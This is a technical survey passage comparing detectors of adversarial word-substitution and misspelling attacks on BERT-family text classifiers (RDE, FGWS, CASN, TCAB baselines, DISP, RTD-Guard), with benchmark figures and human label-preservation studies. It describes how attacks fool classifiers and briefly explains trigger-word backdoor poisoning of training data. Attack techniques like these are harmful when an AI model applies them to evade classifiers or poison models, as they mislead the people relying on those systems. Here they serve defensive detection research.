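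Perplexity also averages over the whole text, so a single substitution affects it less in longer texts. If an attack replaces a word with one that is 1,000 times less probable, and nothing else changes, perplexity rises by 54% in a 16-word sentence but only by 4% in a 161-word review. The perplexity of unaltered reviews varies by much more than 4%. This may be why perplexity was so poor at detecting misspellings in IMDb reviews, where its AUC was 0.55 with BERT as the target. RDE scored 0.91 on the same attacks.

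### Results on successful attacks

The table gives AUC for BERT in the separate-sample design. "Plain Gaussian" fits a Gaussian to the raw representation, without kernel PCA or outlier removal. Yoo and colleagues adapted it from a 2018 detector for images.

| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.977 |
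| IMDb | PWWS | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| IMDb | BAE | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| IMDb | TF-adj | 0.679 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.935 | 0.969 |
| AG News | PWWS | 0.895 | 0.908 | 0.920 | 0.954 |
| AG News | BAE | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.928 | 0.969 |
| AG News | TF-adj | 0.733 | 0.719 | 0.920 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
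| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.768 | 0.810 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 0.766 | 0.870 | 0.665 | 0.964 |
| Yelp | PWWS | 0.742 | 0.910 | 0.669 | 0.949 |
| Yelp | BAE | 0.652 | 0.703 | 0.675 | 0.962 |
| Yelp | TF-adj | 0.631 | 0.823 | 0.667 | 0.964 |

RDE had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS led by 0.001, well within the margin of error.

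RDE's biggest advantage is against BAE and TF-adj, whose substitutes are often too common for FGWS to detect and too fluent to raise perplexity much. RDE can detect attacks that use ordinary words because it relies on a text's position in the model's representation space, which depends on how the model processes the text. At a 10% false positive rate on AG News with BERT, RDE caught 96.6% of BAE attacks, while FGWS caught 64.3%.

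RDE is weaker against PWWS. At that false positive rate, FGWS caught more PWWS attacks than RDE did in five of the eight combinations of dataset and model, including both on SST-2. RDE also does worse on SST-2 in general, catching only 48.0% of BAE attacks on BERT. Yoo and colleagues suggest this is because SST-2's sentences are short.

On Yelp, the plain Gaussian's score depended heavily on the model. It was about 0.67 with BERT but at least 0.945 with RoBERTa, while RDE scored at least 0.949 with both.

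RDE achieved these results without being fitted or tuned on any attacked texts, whereas Yoo and colleagues tuned FGWS on examples of each attack. That is an advantage for a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect. But RDE requires white-box access to the target model and a sample of clean training texts. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* that some companies release a model but keep the training data private.

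Reruns of RDE have had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues, who used the released attacks on BERT, got AUCs within about two percentage points of the original ones in all 12 tests. Bao, Zheng and colleagues trained their own BERT classifiers and generated new attacks in *CASN* (2023). On successful attacks alone, their AUCs for RDE were 4 to 7 points lower than the original ones on IMDb and 3 to 5 points higher on SST-2. RDE's performance therefore seems to depend on the particular classifier, even when the architecture and dataset are the same.

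RDE's performance also depends on how far past the decision boundary an attack goes. Yin and colleagues found that RDE mainly detects adversarial texts near the boundary, and in a test by Yoo and colleagues, its AUC fell when attacks went further past it.

### What changes when failed attacks count

All the results above leave out failed attacks, which are altered texts that did not change the target model's label. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because an attacker who can't query the model will submit some failures. A failed attack doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it still adds a fake review to a company's data.

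When Yoo and colleagues included failures, RDE's AUC changed little for TextFooler and PWWS but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which fail more often. Bao and colleagues report figures for both kinds of test. These are AUCs for BERT on AG News:

| Attack | RDE, successes only | RDE, failures included | FGWS, successes only | FGWS, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.892 | 0.784 |
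| PWWS | 0.939 | 0.854 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| BAE | 0.949 | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.759 |
| TF-adj | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.839 | 0.732 |

FGWS does better than RDE against TF-adj when failed attempts are included. The AUC for a mixture of successes and failures is the weighted average of their separate AUCs, so if 5% of the TF-adj attempts succeeded, as in the collection of Yoo and colleagues, RDE's AUC on the failures alone was about 0.66. RDE has little to detect in a failed attempt, because the text keeps its original label and probably stays close to the other texts in its class.

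Bao and colleagues argue instead that the TF-adj score is low because better attacks produce texts whose representations overlap with those of clean texts. But failed attacks account for most of the drop, since when they counted only successful attacks, RDE did almost as well against TF-adj (0.937) as against PWWS (0.939).

It isn't clear that a detector should flag every failed attack. Yoo and colleagues note that some failed attempts are nearly identical to clean texts, so a low score on this test doesn't prove that the attack is subtle. If an attack ends without changing a word, the detector should pass the text as clean.

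This makes the scores of CASN, Bao and colleagues' detector, surprising. CASN trains a network to remove noise from the representations of clean texts, then measures how far a new text's representation moves during repeated denoising. With failed attempts included, its AUC on AG News was 0.958 against TF-adj and 0.999 against the other three attacks. Scores that high are possible only if CASN can distinguish nearly every failed attempt from clean text. CASN is also slow, taking about an hour to check 3,000 texts on a data-centre GPU. It transfers poorly between subjects, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.75 on AG News when trained on IMDb.

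"Scenario 1" means something different in each of these papers. Yoo and colleagues use it for separate samples, Bao and colleagues for tests that include failed attacks, and Gao, Dou and colleagues for tests that leave them out.

### Still in use in 2026

Zhu and colleagues used this collection in March 2026 to compare their new detector, RTD-Guard, with six earlier ones. Reusing the same attacks makes results from different years easier to compare and saves researchers days of computing. But the four attacks date from 2019 and 2020, and BERT from 2018. The collection contains no substitutions made by people or by newer language models.

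The benchmark is also becoming too easy to distinguish the best detectors from one another. WDR and RTD-Guard both had AUCs above 0.95 in all 12 tests. Zhu and colleagues used only BERT and left out SST-2, the dataset on which RDE had done worst. They also kept the 10% false positive rate, although Yoo and colleagues had called in 2022 for a stricter standard as detectors improved.

Newer attack data doesn't necessarily come from newer attacks. For their GPS detector, which appeared at a 2026 conference, Tuck and Verma generated their own data by attacking RoBERTa and the more recent DeBERTa. They used TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, all from 2020 or earlier, and they too discarded failed attacks.

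## TCAB, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks

Yoo and colleagues' collection covers four word-substitution attacks. Asthana and colleagues built a much larger one, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB), which is also meant for training programs to identify which attack altered a text, so that a defender can trace a campaign of attacks. An earlier version of TCAB appears in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022), a companion study by largely the same team.

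TCAB contains 1,504,607 successful attacks and 909,987 clean texts. Its size makes it useful for training, but in a check of its sentiment datasets, readers no longer saw the original label in about half of the successful attacks.

### How the collection was built

Asthana and colleagues started from six English datasets, three for judging sentiment and three for spotting abuse.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Average length in words | Labels |
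|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | tweets | 17 | negative, neutral, positive |
| IMDb | film reviews | 231 | negative, positive |
| SST-2 | extracts from film reviews | 19 | negative, positive |
| Wikipedia | comments on editors' discussion pages | 68 | toxic, non-toxic |
| Hatebase | tweets | 14 | toxic, non-toxic |
| Civil Comments | comments on news sites | 51 | toxic, non-toxic |

TCAB's attacks target three models trained on each dataset: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a language model of similar design. The attacks come from two open-source libraries, TextAttack and OpenAttack. The libraries offered 29 attacks, but only 12 fooled the models consistently without crashing. Two of the 12 are versions of TextBugger, which leaves 11 distinct attacks. PWWS, the attack that FGWS detects best and that WDR was trained on, is not among them.

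Many of the attack methods in TCAB alter letters instead of replacing words. The six that only replace words (BAE, TextFooler, PSO, IGA, Genetic and its later version, FasterGenetic) account for about 40% of the successful attacks. A detector's overall score on TCAB is therefore a weak indicator of how well it detects word substitutions.

The attacks ran only on texts that the target model had classified correctly, and each attack could query the model at most 500 times per text. In the abuse datasets, they ran only on toxic comments, because attackers are more likely to want to hide abuse than to make a harmless comment look abusive.

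That choice means a detector could do well on Civil Comments and the Wikipedia comments partly by recognising abuse. Asthana and colleagues drew the clean texts at random from the same test sets, where only about 8% of Civil Comments and 10% of the Wikipedia comments are toxic. Their own detectors scored no higher on these two datasets than on the sentiment datasets, so those detectors probably don't rely heavily on recognising abuse.

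One source text can appear in up to 36 attacked versions, one for each pairing of attack and target model. If these versions were split between the training and test data, a detector could learn to recognise the passage itself. To prevent this, TCAB keeps all versions of a source text, along with the clean original, in the same set. The training set holds 60% of the texts, and the validation and test sets hold 20% each.

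Each entry also records the original text, the attack and library used, the number of queries, the share of words changed, and the target model's probabilities before and after the attack. Researchers can use these fields to build stricter tests, for example by leaving one attack or library out of training.

### Uneven success and uneven classes

| Attack | What it changes | IMDb | SST-2 | Civil Comments | Successes on all six datasets |
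|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | letters | 74% | 79% | 99% | 212,000 |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack) | letters and words | 79% | 65% | 97% | 208,000 |
| VIPER | letters | 88% | 63% | 75% | 189,000 |
| PSO | words | 27% | 72% | 62% | 155,000 |
| TextFooler | words | 51% | 94% | 98% | 142,000 |
| HotFlip | letters | 36% | 42% | 75% | 129,000 |
| Pruthi | letters | 19% | 59% | 67% | 127,000 |
| IGA | words | 0% | 59% | 64% | 126,000 |
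| Genetic | words | 46% | 34% | 80% | 94,000 |
| BAE | words | 36% | 68% | 71% | 60,000 |
| TextBugger (TextAttack) | letters | 57% | 68% | 95% | 55,000 |
| FasterGenetic | words | 11% | 30% | 66% | 42,000 |

(VIPER replaces letters with characters that look similar. HotFlip uses the target model's gradients to choose its changes. "Pruthi" is the misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues. The totals add up counts that Asthana and colleagues rounded to the nearest hundred.)

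The cap of 500 queries probably explains much of the attacks' low success rate on IMDb. TextFooler succeeded on 51% of IMDb reviews here, but on 99% in the collection of Yoo and colleagues, where the target was BERT. Ranking the words of an average IMDb review takes about 231 queries, nearly half the cap. Many of those queries are wasted on words that can't affect the result, because the IMDb target models process only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each review.

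Genetic attacks, which breed successive generations of altered texts, need far more queries. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared two search methods on short film reviews under the same limits on similarity. The search method from the Genetic attack used an average of 3,226 queries per review, and TextFooler's used 77. Unsurprisingly, IGA, another genetic attack, never succeeded on IMDb or Wikipedia.

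Success rates only partly explain why some attacks contributed more texts than others. On SST-2, TextFooler had the highest success rate, 94%, but contributed only 5,500 texts, while DeepWordBug succeeded 79% of the time and contributed 74,100. Dividing each count by its success rate gives about 5,900 attempts for TextFooler and 94,000 for DeepWordBug.

The number of attacks on the climate tweets is also hard to reconcile with the stated method. Asthana and colleagues say they attacked a test set made up of a tenth of the 62,356 tweets. With three target models, that allows at most about 18,700 successes per attack, but they list 80,900 for DeepWordBug, so they must have attacked many more tweets than they describe.

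A classifier trained on such uneven data could get a good score by favouring the common attacks. To prevent this, the researchers repeated examples of the rarer attacks until every class was the same size. On SST-2, they used each of FasterGenetic's 1,800 texts about 41 times to match DeepWordBug. The repetition stops the classifier from ignoring FasterGenetic, but it adds no new examples of its attacks.

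### The tasks and the baseline

The two main tasks are detecting an attack and identifying which one was used. To identify the attack, a classifier chooses among 12 labels, one for each of the 11 attacks and one for clean text. TCAB also supports locating the changed words, identifying the target model, and inferring properties of the attack, such as whether it had access to the target model's internals.

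The simplest baseline is a BERT model fine-tuned to do the task from the text alone. The fuller version combines its output with three groups of features:

- **Text features** describe the surface of the text, including its length, punctuation, capital letters, spacing and unusual characters.
- **Language-model features** measure how probable each word is in its context, and the perplexity of the whole passage and its parts.
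- **Target-model features** include the target model's output probabilities, the activity of its internal layers, and its gradients.

Either a logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees makes the final decision. These are the results for attacks on RoBERTa, with the tree ensemble as the fuller baseline:

| Dataset | Detection, BERT alone | Detection, all features | Naming, BERT alone | Naming, all features |
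|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 91.1% | 91.8% | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| IMDb | 93.9% | 97.3% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 59.0% | 65.8% |
| Wikipedia | 88.2% | 92.8% | 46.2% | 56.7% |
| Hatebase | 90.2% | 93.3% | 58.2% | 64.0% |
| Civil Comments | 87.1% | 90.5% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

With all features, balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, ranges from 90.5% to 97.3% for detection and from 56.7% to 80.4% for naming. Guessing would name about 8% of the texts correctly. Asthana and colleagues don't say how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. If the two error rates were equal, the Hatebase detector would flag 6.7% of clean texts. Given 1,000 texts, ten of them attacks, it would catch about nine attacks and wrongly flag about 66 clean texts.

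Locating the changed words is harder. *What Models Know About Their Attackers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods on similar data. The first classified each word from its BERT representation and had an average F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. The second used the target model's internal activity to classify the whole text, then looked for the words that most influenced that classification, and scored 0.63. When an attack changed "vile and tacky" to "hateful and dorky", the BERT method flagged all three words, including the unchanged "and". The second method did not flag "and", but in general it missed more of the changed words.

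### Which features matter

Xie and colleagues added the groups of features one at a time, starting from a BERT representation without fine-tuning. Averaging their results for the tree ensemble over all 18 combinations of dataset and target model gives:

| Features | Detection | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| BERT representation | 74.3% | 30.1% |
| + text features | 80.8% | 50.9% |
| + language-model features | 83.9% | 53.4% |
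| + target-model features | 88.7% | 57.3% |

The gains depend partly on the order in which the feature groups are added, since a later group's gain includes only what the earlier groups missed. Even so, the target-model features add almost as much as the text features for detection, but for naming the attack, simple counts of things like capitals and punctuation add about 21 percentage points and the other two groups together add about six points.

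Some of that gain may come from recognising the library that produced a text. In one example, Genetic changed "YOu moron, do not accuse me" to "You cretin , do not accuse me". Replacing "moron" with "cretin" was the attack. The corrected capital and the extra space before the comma look like side effects of OpenAttack's text processing. OpenAttack's version of TextBugger made the same two changes, while TextAttack's version made neither.

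The classifier's mistakes in naming attacks fit this explanation. Xie and colleagues report that it tends to confuse Genetic, which swaps words, with HotFlip, which chooses its changes from gradients. Both came from OpenAttack. An attacker could remove such traces by restoring the original capitals and spacing, without changing the attack itself.

The target-model features always came from a RoBERTa classifier, even when the attack had targeted BERT or XLNet. Detection was usually a little worse in those cases, but the features still helped. This suggests that a defender can use one model to help detect attacks on another, at least when the two are similar.

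### Why a closed list does not show transfer

In the main tests, the training and test texts come from the same attacks, target models and datasets, and only the source passages differ. A high score is therefore evidence that a classifier can recognise the attack programs it was trained on, run at the same settings, in new passages from the same datasets, but not that it has learned anything common to attacks in general.

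The classifier also can't identify an attack outside the 11 it was trained on. It will either label the text clean or attribute it to one of those 11, which could lead a defender tracing a campaign to blame the wrong tool.

Xie and colleagues did run one test of detection on unseen attacks. They held Pruthi, FasterGenetic and VIPER out of training, then measured how well the detector separated each from clean text. These are the results for the tree ensemble with RoBERTa as the target:

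| Dataset | All attacks seen | Pruthi unseen | FasterGenetic unseen | VIPER unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 88.2% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| IMDb | 97.2% | 69.3% | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| SST-2 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Wikipedia | 93.3% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Hatebase | 93.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Civil Comments | 84.4% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 66.1% |

The average over unseen attacks is 86%, compared with 91% when the detector has seen every attack. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all the attacks and the others cover one each. Some scores drop much further than the average. IMDb has the best score when the detector has seen every attack, 97.2%, but one of the worst on an unseen attack, 69.3%.

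The test is also easier than it sounds. FasterGenetic is closely related to Genetic and IGA, which are in the training data, and Pruthi's misspellings resemble those of DeepWordBug. VIPER is more distinctive, but its odd characters are easy to see. A harder test for word substitution would leave out BAE, the only attack in the collection that takes whole words from a masked language model.

The tree ensemble transferred well to an unseen target model, detecting attacks with 87% accuracy on average and identifying the attack method with 57%. In a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues, classifiers trained to infer properties of an attack transferred poorly to a new dataset. Those that used the target model's internal activity scored 50% to 55%, and those that used BERT representations scored 54% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The target-model features had worked better on familiar data, so the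 ranking of features can reverse when the subject of the text changes.

WDR, by contrast, transferred between IMDb and AG News with almost no loss in performance. It also uses the target model's response, but reduces it to a sorted list of margins that have the same meaning on any dataset. Averages of a network's internal activity reflect the topic of the text as well as the attack.

### Do the attacked texts keep their labels?

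TCAB includes every attack that changed the target model's label, even if it also changed the meaning of the text. IGA, for example, turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic". Pruthi and DeepWordBug misspelled the same word as "amateirish" and "aateurish", which a reader would still take as criticism.

To estimate how often this happens, Asthana and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or toxicity, with five ratings per text. They counted a label as preserved if the median rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label, or at exactly 3 for neutral tweets. By this measure, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The figure was about 81% on each abuse dataset, but 48.3% on climate tweets, 50.7% on SST-2 and 52.4% on IMDb.

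The overall figure is too high for the full collection, because the sample drew about equally on most of the datasets, while climate tweets and SST-2 supply about two thirds of the collection's attacks. Weighting each dataset's rate by its number of attacks lowers the figure to about 57%.

However, the ratings probably overstate the damage the attacks did. VIPER only replaces letters with similar-looking ones, which can make a review tiring to read but shouldn't change the opinion it expresses. Yet the crowdworkers' ratings matched the original label for 54% of VIPER's SST-2 texts and 35% of its IMDb texts. Their ratings would probably have disagreed with the labels of many unaltered texts too, especially because a median of exactly 3 counted as a changed label on both datasets. The published results include no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison.

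The misspelling attacks can serve as a rough substitute for that missing control. On SST-2, 58% of DeepWordBug's texts, 61% of Pruthi's and 67% of TextAttack's TextBugger texts kept their label, compared with 31% of BAE's. Each percentage is based on about 90 texts and could be off by ten points, but the gap is much larger than that. If about 62% is the most this rating method would give for texts whose meaning is intact, BAE changed the apparent opinion in about half of its SST-2 texts.

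A study that used unaltered texts as a control supports this reading. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label film and service reviews as positive or negative. They labelled 88.8% of unaltered texts correctly, and 71.9% of texts altered by nine word-level attacks. Accuracy on texts altered by IGA (87.5%) and TextFooler (85.9%) did not differ significantly from accuracy on unaltered texts. Accuracy was 55.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, for BAE and CLARE, which both take words from a masked language model.

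TextFooler's 85.9% is twice the 43% it got on SST-2 in TCAB. Part of the gap must come from how the question was worded, since Dyrmishi and colleagues gave people no neutral option. BAE does badly in both studies. This matters for detection because BAE's texts are the hardest for FGWS to find, and many of them are not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

Later attacks have the same problem. *LBA* (2026), a paper on attacks that see only the target model's labels, used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly, but gave the original label to only 61% to 66% of the versions altered by five attacks. For news items, the figures were 89.4% for the originals and 73% to 87% for the altered versions.

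### The re-examination by Morris and colleagues

An altered text can keep its label and still lose much of its meaning. Morris and colleagues set a stricter standard for attacks that try to substitute synonyms. The altered text should preserve the original meaning, contain no new grammatical errors and look unaltered to a reader. They then checked whether TextFooler and Genetic met this standard.

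They showed crowdworkers both versions of a text and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked whether the two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when most of the words match. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70, both below the 4 that would mean people agreed on average. For example, TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just" in "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT's label went from negative to positive with 99.8% confidence.

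LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of Genetic's. Many were errors people rarely make, such as "i can't compares" and "we can appreciative it anyway".

In the test of suspicion, crowdworkers judged whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered. They flagged 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and 18.6% of the originals. They therefore missed 43% of the attacks and raised more false alarms than most of the programs described so far, although they had only the text and no access to the target model.

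Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The resulting attack, TF-adj, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and at least 0.98 between the original and altered passages, and it rejects any change that adds a grammatical error.

| | IMDb | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning score, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
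| Meaning score, TF-adj | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TF-adj | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success rate, TF-adj without its word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word-similarity limit accounts for most of the drop in success. Removing only the grammar check raised the success rate by about one point at most. TextFooler therefore succeeds mainly by replacing words with ones that people don't regard as synonyms. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to substitutions that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion applies to the attacks they tested, and a better search or source of synonyms could find more such substitutions.

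### What a detector learns from invalid examples

An invalid example is still correctly labelled for training a detector, because an attack program did alter the text, but it can teach the detector the wrong thing. "The acting is enthusiastic" is an ordinary sentence with no rare or awkward word, and the target model classifies it correctly. The model probably reacts to it much as it does to any other favourable remark. Training a detector to flag this sentence tends to teach it to flag genuine praise, or to rely on some irrelevant pattern in the dataset.

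Several such cases come from BAE. In one, BAE changed "never" to "still" in "it never manages to put them on the same path", and RoBERTa rated the review positive with 98.2% confidence. A detector that doesn't flag this text is scored as wrong, even though positive is a reasonable label for the new sentence. Detectors' poor scores against BAE may therefore be partly due to texts that the model classified reasonably.

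Ungrammatical examples have the opposite effect and make detection look too easy. Morris and colleagues counted 25 cases of a wrong verb form after words such as "can't" in the original texts and 328 in the altered ones. A detector could do well on TextFooler by learning that one error, but this would not help against TF-adj, which screens its output with a grammar checker.

One remedy is to have people filter the data, but this is expensive. Asthana and colleagues spent about $3,200 on rating 5,581 texts. At that rate, rating all 1.5 million attacks would cost about $860,000.

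Automatic filtering is cheaper. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 versions of attacks on toxicity classifiers and collected 936,742 altered comments, almost half of which were exact duplicates. They removed the duplicates and filtered the rest with a grammar checker, a classifier of natural-sounding text and two models that judge toxicity, which left 264,672 comments. The toxicity models removed, for example, a comment in which "incompetent idiots running Seattle" had become "capable geeks running Seattle". In samples of 200 comments, people judged 88.5% of the raw texts and 94.2% of the filtered ones to be toxic.

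Filtering the attacks made little difference to training. Adding unfiltered attacks to a DistilBERT toxicity classifier's training data cut the success rate of the filtered attacks against it from 75.0% to 16.6%, and adding filtered attacks cut it to 14.6%. For a second classifier, the unfiltered data worked very slightly better. The difference was small because most of the raw comments were still toxic, so there was little to filter out.

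Sentiment data leave more room for improvement, but the effects in the only available comparison were also modest. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler attacks to a film-review classifier's training data, which slightly lowered its accuracy on clean text. Adding 825 TF-adj attacks slightly raised that accuracy. Neither set made the classifier noticeably harder to attack.

Both experiments trained classifiers to resist attacks, and a detector could respond differently. A classifier trained on "the acting is enthusiastic" with the label "negative" learns something false, but the label "attacked" would teach a detector something true, though useless. Invalid attacks are a greater danger in a detector's test data than in its training data, because a score that pools them with valid attacks can't show whether the detector missed texts that fooled the model or texts that the model read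 correctly.

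## Networks trained to spot replaced words: DISP and RTD-Guard

A detector can also judge each word of a text separately and mark the ones that look replaced. DISP, from 2019, learns this from texts that its developers altered. RTD-Guard, from March 2026, uses a language model that had already learned to spot replaced words during its general training, so it needed no further training.

### DISP: one network marks the words, another repairs them

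*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents DISP as the first method to block attacks on language classifiers without retraining them. DISP uses two networks, both built on BERT.

1. The discriminator reads the text and decides, for each token, whether someone has altered it. It bases the decision on BERT's representation of the token in its context.
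2. The embedding estimator hides each marked token, reads the two tokens on either side, and predicts the word vector that the original should have.
3. DISP finds a word whose vector is close to the prediction and puts it into the text, which then goes to the target model.

The estimator predicts a vector because a word of similar meaning is usually enough to restore the label. In one review, DISP replaced the misspelling "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier correctly labeled the review positive.

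To train the discriminator, Zhou and colleagues alter ordinary reviews in five ways and draw new alterations on every pass through the data. The program labels the tokens as it changes them, so nobody has to do it by hand. The test attacks use the same five kinds of alteration. For each test review, the program makes 50 altered versions and picks one that changes a BERT classifier's label. If none does, it picks the version on which the classifier is least confident. This search is much cruder than the word-by-word search of TextFooler or PWWS.

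| Alteration | "Best" becomes | SST-2: F1 for marking tokens | IMDb: F1 for marking tokens | SST-2: accuracy under attack | SST-2: accuracy with DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | beast | 92.8 | 65.2 | 65.0% | 82.8% |
| Delete a letter | be s t | 89.1 | 61.2 | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Swap two letters | bets | 91.0 | 63.9 | 67.7% | 83.0% |
| Random word | aggrandize | 73.3 | 44.5 | 53.9% | 77.7% |
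| Neighbour in a word-vector space | way | 51.5 | 20.4 | 65.6% | 77.8% |

(The classifier's accuracy on clean SST-2 text was 92.3%. The "be s t" example is as Zhou and colleagues print it.)

DISP is best at finding misspellings and worst at finding neighbour swaps, which are the closest of the five types of change to a real word-substitution attack. In the neighbour-swap test on IMDb, only one in five of the tokens it marked had been altered, and it found only one in five of the altered tokens.

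Neighbour swaps cut BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 94.3% to 86.2%, and DISP restored it to 93.5%. Correct repairs alone are unlikely to explain this recovery. The attacked reviews probably lay close to the decision boundary, so DISP's mistaken changes to other words also pushed them back to the correct side, much as RS&V's random replacements do.

Zhou and colleagues also tested DISP on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. One alteration per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. They conclude that BERT is extremely vulnerable on this task, but many of BERT's new labels were probably right, because a random word or a misspelling often makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable.

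DISP protected the SST-2 classifier almost as well when trained on IMDb as when trained on SST-2 (average accuracy of 80.1% compared with 80.8%). This was an easy test of transfer, because both datasets consist of film reviews and the alterations were of the same kinds.

Mozes and colleagues tested DISP on harder attacks, which search for effective substitutes. It caught 66.2% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa on IMDb and 59.6% on SST-2, with false positive rates of 9.4% and 11.9%. FGWS caught about 10 and 6 percentage points more at almost the same false positive rates, but DISP handles a wider range of attacks because it also covers misspellings.

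DISP's repairs can match the attack only loosely. In one example, a sentence about an "impertinent odoriferous" romantic comedy, DISP changed "impertinent" to "little", left "odoriferous" alone, and needlessly changed "a" to "the". RoBERTa's label still went back to positive, with 79.3% confidence.

### Replaced-token detection

A discriminator trained on a few kinds of artificial alteration may not recognise others. One remedy is to train it more broadly first. *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (2022) describes a detector that is trained first to tell artificially modified text from natural text, and then on real attacks.

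ELECTRA is a language model whose pre-training resembles the first of those stages on a much larger scale. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, a generator and a discriminator, on a task they call replaced-token detection. The training program hides a random 15% of the tokens in a passage, or 25% for the largest version, and the generator, a small masked language model, fills each gap with a token drawn from its predictions. The discriminator then estimates whether each token in the resulting passage is original.

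Suppose the passage is "the bank raised its rates" and the generator replaces "raised" with "changed". The discriminator should mark "changed" as replaced and the other four words as original. If the generator produces "raised", that word counts as original too.

For the token at position t, the discriminator calculates

D(x, t) = sigmoid(w · h(x)ₜ)

where h(x)ₜ is its representation of the token in context, w is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability that the token is original. The penalty during training is −ln D for an original token and −ln(1 − D) for a replaced one. If the discriminator gives "changed" a 90% chance of being original, the penalty is 2.3. For a word that really is original, the same estimate costs only 0.1.

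Developers normally discard the generator after pre-training and adapt the discriminator to another task. RTD-Guard, by Zhu and colleagues, uses the discriminator without further training, because its original task, spotting replaced words, is close to what a defender needs.

The two tasks differ, because ELECTRA's generator fills random positions without access to the original words, while an attack picks influential words and usually replaces them with near-synonyms. BAE is the closest match among the common attacks, because it also takes its words from a masked language model. That is some reason to expect ELECTRA to do well on BAE, the attack that FGWS handles worst. ELECTRA's pre-training also seems to make it sensitive to bad grammar. Clark and colleagues found it particularly effective on CoLA, and suggest this is because spotting unacceptable sentences is similar to spotting fake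 tokens.

Others had used ELECTRA's discriminator against backdoor attacks before RTD-Guard, so Zhu and colleagues' claim to be the first to use replaced-token detection against adversarial text is true only in a narrow sense. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a trigger word in a classifier's training data so that the word later makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose. *BFClass* (2021) uses the discriminator to find possible triggers, then compares the classifier's output before and after removing them, which is close to RTD-Guard's procedure. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) uses the discriminator as a second check on texts that another detector has flagged. This check cleared more of the wrongly flagged texts but also let some poisoned ones through.

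### RTD-Guard's four steps

1. ELECTRA's discriminator gives each token of the text x a probability of having been replaced, which is 1 − D.
2. RTD-Guard replaces the five tokens with the highest probabilities with a mask marker, producing a second text, xᵐ.
3. It runs the target model on both texts. If c is the label the model gives to x, the score is S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)², the squared change in the model's confidence in that label.
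4. It flags the text if S is above a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.09.

One of their examples is a news item about an email scam, which a BERT classifier labelled "Sci/Tech" with 97% confidence. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label became "World" with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion", part of "leiter" and one unaltered word, the "chief" in "police chief". The classifier then gave "Sci/Tech" 96%, which leaves at most 4% for "World". The score is therefore at least

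S = (0.54 − 0.04)² = 0.25

and RTD-Guard flags the text. If masking five words of a clean text lowered the model's confidence from 0.97 to 0.85, the score would be 0.014, and the text would pass.

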